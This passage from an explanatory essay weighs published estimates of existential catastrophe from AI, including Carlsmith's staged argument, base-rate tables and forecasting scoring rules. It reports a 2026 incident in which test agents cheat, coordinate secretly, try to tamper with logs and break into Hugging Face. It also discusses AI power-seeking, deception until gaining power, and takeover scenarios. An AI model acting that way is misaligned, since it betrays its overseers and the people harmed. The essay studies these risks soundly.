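A common objection is that a number built from six guesses reflects the method more than it reflects AI. The method can push an estimate down, because people hesitate to write 99% and the product of many near-certainties therefore tends to come out too low. If ten stages each deserve 99%, their product is about 90%, but writing 90% for each gives about 35%. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

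When estimating the later stages, it is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety has turned out to be difficult and the early warnings have not been enough, so the fifth stage is more likely than it seems from today. And a catastrophe does not need every stage. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

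But the method can also push an estimate up. People who avoid writing 99% may also avoid writing 1%, and if they put 20% on a stage that should be 1%, the final answer is twenty times too high. Shortening the chain doesn't fix this, because a single stage can hide several things that must all go wrong. Carlsmith also had two broader doubts. The scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. In addition, most of Carlsmith's friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

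As a check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three stages and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Versions that used the probability of survival rather than disaster at each stage also implied a risk of about 5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-stage version and tried to keep the answers consistent.

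Nobody knows how large either bias is or can correct the 5% for them. The stages are more useful for finding where two people disagree, even though small disagreements at each stage multiply into a large one in the final estimate.

### Whether "below one percent" needs evidence too

Anyone who puts the risk below one percent is more than 99% confident that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe. People with higher estimates argue that this confidence requires strong evidence, and that nobody has such evidence about a technology that does not exist yet.

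Suppose a sceptic has an argument that would reduce the risk to zero if it were sound. The sceptic is 95% sure of the argument, and would put the risk at 30% without it. The overall estimate is then:

0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%

To get below one percent, this sceptic would have to be about 97% sure of the argument. This result depends heavily on the 30% the sceptic would fall back to if the argument failed. A sceptic who would fall back to only 2% needs to be just over 50% sure. The demand for strong evidence therefore works best against people who already find the five steps fairly plausible. The steps still need their own support, because otherwise the same reasoning would give every imaginable disaster a probability above one percent.

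People who hold this position point to what happened to other species as a rough precedent. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions, and the usual explanation is human intelligence. Humans did not need to hate chimpanzees to gain this power. By analogy, they argue, people should hesitate to create something more intelligent than themselves.

Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably survive less well than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain human dominance as much as raw intelligence does. Most importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while developers can shape many aspects of the systems they train. The analogy makes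 a loss of control easier to take seriously, but it is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a loss would happen.

### Replies to the first objections

Gowers began studying the subject seriously only in 2026, after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He describes the debate as a stack of layers, with the objections that occur to people immediately at the bottom, then the usual replies, then the replies to those replies. His own objections had mostly come from the bottom layer, including in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was recorded in January 2025 but never released.

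The main objection is that AI would have to want to kill us, and it has no wants. One possible reply draws on Carlsmith's definition, which requires only that a system make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. A chess program, for example, will capture an opponent's queen without having any feelings about winning. The danger in this argument comes from the plans, so a sceptic would have to show that future AI will not make long-range plans, or that people can keep those plans harmless.

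A related objection is that a truly intelligent machine would be wise enough to be kind. Carlsmith answers with another chess example. If you program a system to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it gets better at losing and does not discover that it ought to win. (A machine could still learn exactly what people mean by "good" without acting on it.)

These replies remove some reasons for dismissing the risk, but they do not show that the risk is high. Gowers reports being far too uncertain to establish a particular figure and does not try to.

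Another first reaction is to ask how AI could kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the possibilities by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, and gives an example for each class. It defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is slightly broader than extinction. Tsimerman, a mathematician, founded the institute that Gowers advises and announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026.

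| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Automated drone forces answer each border violation with a larger attack until war kills almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in realistic simulations until they have removed the flaws |
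| AI itself | AI systems win a war with human allies, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman define these classes so that every AI-driven omnicide fits at least one. They give no probabilities, and the vivid details do not make their stories any more likely. But the classification does show a gap in Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only AI that seeks power in unintended ways. In three of the five classes, humans intend to kill, and a full estimate of the risk from AI would have to add those cases.

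### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most evidence for the second and third steps came from theory and small experiments. People who hold this position now cite an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, a nonprofit.

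The agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skill. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. Roughly 700 coordinated to do things none of them could have done alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

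This is direct evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, gain access nobody gave them, and try to hide what they have done. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from trying to harm people or hold power permanently. People also discovered and investigated what happened, and the damage from a break-in at one company is far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth stage.

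The cause is still uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside researchers would need to investigate it, including the ability to run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. If the behaviour came from a flaw in how OpenAI trained these particular models, it may be easy to fix, but if this kind of training tends to produce it, the second step of the argument becomes much stronger.

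In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. In Carlsmith's scheme, a warning shot raises the probability of the third stage because it suggests that safe systems are hard to build, but it lowers the probabilities of the fourth and fifth because it gives people a chance to correct the problem. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

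Besides the Hugging Face case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists AI agents that complete software tasks lasting hours, the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and an incident in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people. Most of this supports the first two of Carlsmith's stages, since companies are building capable agents and finding customers for them. It provides less evidence about whether AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down. Scribner notes that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

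Some of the evidence comes from people outside the AI companies. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) presents the letter partly as an answer to the suspicion that companies are exaggerating. Mathematicians can judge for themselves how fast AI is improving at mathematics, so their letter is good evidence about capabilities. They are not as well placed to judge what goals future systems will have or whether governments could regain control.

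### Near certainty and a coin flip

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the most extreme version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, they concluded that nobody knows how to ensure that an advanced AI's actions match human interests. They differ from Carlsmith mainly in being more confident about the later stages of his argument. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, think a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that such a system would be lethally dangerous. Someone who gave 95% to each of Carlsmith's last four stages would put the probability of existential catastrophe at 81% if the first two stages had happened.

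The book's title is a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, though readers can easily miss the "if" when the title is quoted. MIRI also believes that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent the catastrophe. A person could therefore agree with the title and still give a much lower overall probability of catastrophe because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

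An estimate near certainty needs strong evidence, just as one below one percent does, and many readers think the book lacks it. Kraus (2025) makes this complaint in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and so do Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI's clarity with most people in AI safety, who are "uncertain and confused". But even if such criticism lowers an estimate from 99% to 50%, or to 5%, the estimate is still above one percent.

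In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published in October 2026, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expected actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Irving argued that several basic debates about AI are unresolved and will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so people should pause AI development now.

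Irving thinks AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Companies train AI in very similar skills. The incidents of 2026 involved early forms of all four, although nobody has shown how much of each would be enough.

Irving says that survival depends on AI's capacities, its motivations and human actions. Suppose each independently has a 50% chance of going badly. The probability that everyone dies is then 12.5% if all three must go badly and 87.5% if any one is enough, so unresolved debates do not by themselves produce a figure of 50%. Both results are far above one percent, but only because the example gives each factor even odds. Someone who thinks AI's motivations will almost certainly be harmless has no reason to accept those odds.

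## The case for an estimate below one percent

The best-known low estimates come from the superforecasters in the XPT (0.38% for extinction) and the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues (0.12% for existential catastrophe). The most detailed arguments for a low figure come from writers who give no estimate of their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet but say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Readers therefore have to judge how far each argument should lower their estimate of the risk, and whether it applies to lesser disasters as well as to extinction.

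### Failed predictions and base rates

People have often predicted the end of the world, including during the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and so far they have always been wrong. A forecaster who dismissed every such warning would have been right each time, but this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that expects very fast AI progress, gives a counterexample to relying on base rates. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases and predicted a pandemic, while "base-raters" doubted this because the world rarely changes so quickly. Base-raters are usually right, but they were badly wrong about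 the coronavirus.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that estimates should start there. They cannot stay there, since every kind of disaster has a base rate of zero until the first one happens. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a way to continue. If something has failed to happen in n opportunities, the rule puts its chance at the next opportunity at 1/(n + 2). Our species is about 300,000 years old and has therefore survived 3,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next century is:

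1 / (3,000 + 2) = 0.033%

That is about a thirtieth of one percent, and it covers every cause of extinction, so AI's share would be smaller. But none of those 3,000 centuries had advanced AI in it. Other reference classes give very different answers. The numbers of accidents and technologies in this table are rough assumptions for the sake of the example:

| Past cases | Record | Chance of extinction |
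|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents | One per century kills 10,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer | 0.0001% per century |
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.01% per century |
| Centuries of human history | 3,000, with no extinction | 0.03% per century |
| Major technologies | 100, none of which has killed everyone | 1% per technology |
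| Technologies that might be able to kill everyone | Two (nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens), neither of which has | 25% per technology |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours | Four, all extinct | 83% per species |

The last figure is more than half a million times the first. Laplace's rule starts from even odds when there is no record, so a short list of cases always gives a high number. The 25% therefore reflects the rule more than anything about weapons. The bottom row uses the general form of the rule, (4 + 1)/(4 + 2). Researchers still dispute why the species in that row died out.

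The accident figure is just as fragile. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal did a similar calculation with real data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of such an attack over 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the calculation extends the trend over seven more, so a slight change in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller. In the table, if each tenfold increase in deaths made an accident thirty times rarer instead of ten times rarer, the result would fall by a factor of more than 600.

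Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class fits AI. Someone who sees AI as a danger like those humanity has survived before will find 0.03% a sensible starting point, while someone who sees it as a rival species will start from the bottom row of the table. These two people cannot use base rates to settle who is right, because that depends on what AI will be like.

titotal also has an answer to the complaint that nobody could be more than 99% confident about such an uncertain subject. Suppose you ask a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a crater-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's modesty has made the answer 700 times too high. This shows that people can be ignorant of a subject and still be right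 to think an event very unlikely. It does not show that AI catastrophe is such an event. Geologists can study Yellowstone's past eruptions, and nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Some sceptics expect AI to cause terrible disasters but still put the risk of extinction well below one percent, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this argument in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tested the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed that AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

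Nuclear war came out as the least likely route. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. A pathogen would do better, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 alive:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

A combination of pathogens might get close to 100%, and AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. The third route was climate change. Ordinary warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the amount of plastic factories already make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

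The team could not rule out extinction by disease or greenhouse gases. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be very hard, and that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running once no people were left to maintain it. If it lacked any one of these, the attempt would fail. The four requirements are not independent, since a system good enough to take over chemical plants unnoticed would probably be good at persuasion too. Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to.

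How far this lowers an estimate depends on which outcome is being estimated. In Vermeer's view, a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, but 3,000 survivors would count as extinction under the XPT's definition. The plague's 800,000 survivors would fall below the one-million threshold that Rosenberg and colleagues set for an unrecoverable collapse, although the population would have to stay below it for a million years. The plague's death toll would be nearly ten times the threshold for a global catastrophe. The RAND study is therefore a reason to give a low estimate for extinction, but it offers hardly any support for a low estimate for global catastrophe.

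The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. Once in control, an AI could kill the rest by any method and over any length of time. The comparison leaves out the invading army that made the threat believable, but the general point is sound. For anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, it weakens RAND's argument considerably. It has less effect on forecasts of extinction by 2100, because an AI that took control in 2080 and was in no hurry might leave people alive well past that date, and it would still need some reason to kill them.

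### Slow adoption and physical limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them, and each step has its own limits on its speed. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car that learns by making mistakes on real roads can kill someone. Drug trials and economic experiments cannot be hurried much because they involve people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI gains access to important systems this slowly, people will have time to find its faults.

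The AI Futures Project thinks this argument focuses on the wrong adopters. Hospitals are slow to buy new software, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies, which matter most for the speed of research, can use a new model as soon as it works. The group also doubts that a physical limit explains the slow progress of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress shows only that older AI systems needed far more practice than people do.

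By 2026 both sides could point to evidence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that economic growth in the United States has been average and that unemployment is below five percent, as their theory would predict. But they say they never based their argument about misuse on slow adoption, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They accept that hospitals, schools and power grids face real danger from AI-assisted attacks. An AI that attacks without human orders does not need its target to adopt it either, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

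Many high estimates assume that an AI that improves itself could quickly become far more capable than people, leaving little time to react. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this idea relies on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. One of his reasons, according to a *Summary* of the paper, is that computer hardware has improved enormously over fifty years while the resulting gains in intelligence have shrunk. Economists see something similar in other fields, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the sharp fall in research productivity a basic fact about growth. It also reports a reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that growth can still accelerate if the returns to new ideas diminish slowly enough. Even if Thorstad is right, his argument makes a sudden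 takeover less likely but has much less force against a gradual one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. They think humans are already close to the best possible performance in some areas, and that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has not failed yet, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, after the professionals had led by a wide margin in spring 2025. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. People often give to charity willingly, so this is not a clean test of whether AI could persuade them to do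 something dangerous, but it does make Vermeer's requirement of human helpers look easier to meet.

### What AI would want and what companies would sell

Even a very capable AI might not try to take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an AI achieve most goals, that AI systems will therefore seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might likewise refrain from seizing power.

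The degree of misalignment matters too. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated a dangerous error by imagining an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives. Modern systems understand instructions far better than the simple game-playing programs used in many standard examples of misaligned AI.

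But a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may still do the wrong thing when it is rewarded for results. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident could probably have explained why cheating and breaking into other companies' computers are wrong. Their behaviour makes Thorstad's second claim much harder to doubt. It gives little support to the third, because the agents were trying to get a good test score. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim. This is a reason to distrust a high estimate, but it does not by itself justify a low one.

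(Some of Thorstad's work has no bearing on the size of the risk. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes a paper which argues that people who think the risk is high should be less enthusiastic about reducing it. If something else is likely to destroy humanity soon anyway, surviving one danger secures less of a future.)

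Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on market pressure to keep AI safe than on AI systems having good motives. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence.

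This works best when customers can see the fault and know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media was an exception, because its harms are hard to trace to a product, and that mining, steamboats and meatpacking became safer only after governments stepped in. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so an estimate based on their argument would have to add that risk separately. The AI Futures Project mentions a case where the fault was obvious but the market did little. In 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew it, then put it back, and millions of people kept using it.

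Commercial pressure offers the least protection against an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so, because customers see no fault before then. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it, and developers can inspect an AI's internal workings in a way that no one can inspect a human liar's. The AI Futures Project accepts that these methods may work while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they will work for long after that.

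### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Technologies usually cause small accidents before large ones, and people respond. After the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced rules to halt trading when prices fall too fast. Some LEAP forecasters expected AI to follow the same course.

The Hugging Face break-in counts in favour of this argument because it was the kind of limited, visible failure the argument predicts. But the argument also depends on governments and companies responding well, and Kapoor and Narayanan are less optimistic about that. They favour resilience, which means strengthening the things an attack would hit, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding software flaws in hospitals before attackers do. In their 2026 essay, they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming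 and say they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits.

Today's standards of transport safety took more than a century to develop, so sceptics who expect slow AI progress can rely more on warnings than those who expect fast progress.

### What faster progress does to a low estimate

None of these arguments has to be decisive to bring an estimate below one percent. Carlsmith's six stages multiply to 5.1%. Suppose a sceptic accepts most of them but thinks that commercial pressure will make safe systems easier to build, and so lowers the third stage from 40% to 20%. The sceptic also expects warnings and physical obstacles to stop most failures from spreading, and lowers the fifth from 40% to 10%:

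0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.64%

A person can be at most 90% sure that any one stage will fail and still be more than 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe.

However, if the progress of 2025 and 2026 removes all doubt about the first two stages, the sceptic's estimate rises above one percent, to 1.2%, even if the sceptic's opinions about how AI will behave have not changed.

If the sceptic thinks that one in three such catastrophes would kill everyone, the estimated risk of extinction is about 0.4%. Some of the reasons to expect survivors, such as the limited number of warheads and the remoteness of some islands, do not depend on the pace of AI research. But Vermeer's fourth requirement, that AI can keep operating without people, becomes easier to meet as robots improve.

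## The case that no number is justified

Carlsmith and a sceptic can put very different guesses into the same six stages, and no measurement shows whose are better. Some critics who conclude that no number is justified mean that a probability of AI extinction is meaningless, because only repeated events have probabilities. Others think it is meaningful but that nobody can estimate it reliably. A critic can also hold that such an estimate is an illegitimate reason for a government to restrict people's freedom.

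In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are too unreliable to be legitimate grounds for coercion, but they do not call them meaningless. They accept forecasting AI extinction as an academic activity and allow that companies may find it helpful.

### Past cases, theory and judgment

Most risk estimates come from past cases, and people have looked for some that resemble human extinction caused by AI. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, considered the fate of other intelligent species and earlier threats to humanity, but also gave reasons to distrust the comparison, such as that past extinctions had biological causes that may differ from anything AI would do. Choosing between such cases is a problem because the ones in the previous section gave estimates from 0.0001% to 83%.

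A trusted theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief smashes plaster busts of Napoleon because one of six contains a jewel. Anyone who knows this can put the chance that the first bust contains the jewel at one in six, without any record of similar thefts.

Estimates of asteroid risk combine the two methods. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, so astronomers extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Researchers then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact must be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. If impacts of that size happen once in a million years, for example, the chance of one in the next century is 1 in 10,000.

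No calculation like the one for asteroids exists for AI. Some researchers have assumed that a system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and have used this to predict when such a system might arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid calculation. Even if we knew the date, we would not know whether people would lose control of the system.

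The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. When seven members of the forecasting team Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of various catastrophes, they used the best model where one existed and otherwise pooled their own opinions. Forecasters who rely on opinion are asking readers to trust them because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at one kind of question need not carry over to a very different kind. In their example, if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

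The written reasoning from the XPT supports their doubts. Some participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Anyone could come up with these scenarios, and they do not lead to a probability. The estimates differed accordingly, with the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

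Narayanan and Kapoor describe their argument as empirical, so new evidence could weaken it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, makes it easier to judge whether AI agents will pursue unintended goals, but it does not provide a theory or a reference class for the whole chain of events leading to existential catastrophe.

### Whether a track record can expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a long track record could not show which forecasters overestimate the probability of unlikely dangers, because of how scoring rules work.

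The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says that rain is 70% likely scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. A perfect score is zero. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and the same forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe, as MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*

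Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the exact probabilities of the events they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a fixed floor. If the floor is 1%, for example, G reports 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster but may not score better over a short run of questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

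The hundred million comes from comparing F's advantage with the effect of luck. G goes wrong only on events with true probabilities below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all questions. On those, G loses an amount on the order of ε per question, so F's average advantage over all questions is on the order of ε². Luck in which events happen moves each forecaster's average score by roughly 1/√N after N questions. The advantage becomes visible only when luck is smaller:

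1/√N < ε², so N > 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000 when ε = 0.01

This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so either could get an easier set. That assumption has some basis, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that people on open forecasting sites choose their own questions and can improve their raw scores by choosing easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

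But a tournament can give everyone the same questions, as the XPT did. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters by the difference between their scores on each event. This method gives a very different answer for F and G.

Let p be an event's true probability and D be F's logarithmic score minus G's. If p is above ε, both forecasters say the same thing and D is exactly zero, whatever happens. If p is below ε, there are two possibilities:

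- The event does not happen, and F gains a little: D = ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − ε) ≈ ε − p
- The event happens, and F loses: D = ln p − ln ε = −ln(ε/p)

The event happens with probability p. Averaging over all questions, including the many where D is zero, gives F's expected advantage:

mean of D ≈ ∫₀^ε (ε − p) dp − ∫₀^ε p ln(ε/p) dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

This is on the order of ε², as before. The difference is in the luck, which now cancels on every question where the forecasts agree. Almost all the remaining variation comes from the few rare events that happen:

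variance of D ≈ ∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) proves that the average difference between two forecasters' scores on the same events approaches a normal distribution. A normally distributed lead has a 95% chance of being positive when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

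Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2

N = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000 when ε = 0.01

The number of questions needed therefore grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε⁴. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million also leaves out constants. Including them raises the figure to about two billion when the questions are different, and using the same questions reduces that by a factor of 20,000. Under the Brier score, using the same questions reduces the number from about two trillion to about 81,000.

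Nobody will answer 108,000 questions, but F and G agree on 99% of them. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. This figure is approximate because only five or so of those events would happen, and the normal distribution fits such small numbers poorly. Some forecasters in the data for *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* made more than 1,000 forecasts.

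A larger disagreement can be tested with even fewer questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of the events happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the overestimation of unlikely dangers "simply empirically undetectable". They also write that no scoring rule penalises it adequately, but MacKay describes one for earthquakes under which forecasters lose almost a tenth of their normal payment each time they give a one in ten chance of an earthquake and none happens.

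Their other objections to track records still hold. Nobody can find 300 past events that resemble human extinction from AI, and a forecaster who is excellent on earthquakes and epidemics might still exaggerate the danger from AI. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check. Answers to shared questions can reveal a general habit of exaggeration, but they cannot show that a forecaster without that habit is right about AI.

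### Why the published figures might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They argue that in the smaller AI safety community, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They also expect some bias among forecasters, because many forecasting enthusiasts belong to the effective altruism movement and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

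The XPT only partly fits this account. Its experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have ties to effective altruism, so this kind of selection probably inflated the experts' median more than the superforecasters', if it inflated either.

It is also hard to separate selection from persuasion. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that their disagreement partly follows how much they have encountered the main ideas in AI safety. This pattern would appear whether people who already worry seek out these ideas or the ideas are good and convince those who study them.

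Scoring rules could add another upward push. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens loses an infinite amount and can never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who are unsure should report the higher end of their range. In a footnote they make the more exact point that a proper scoring rule rewards the mean of the range, which may be much higher than the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is:

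(0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 1) / 5 ≈ 0.22%

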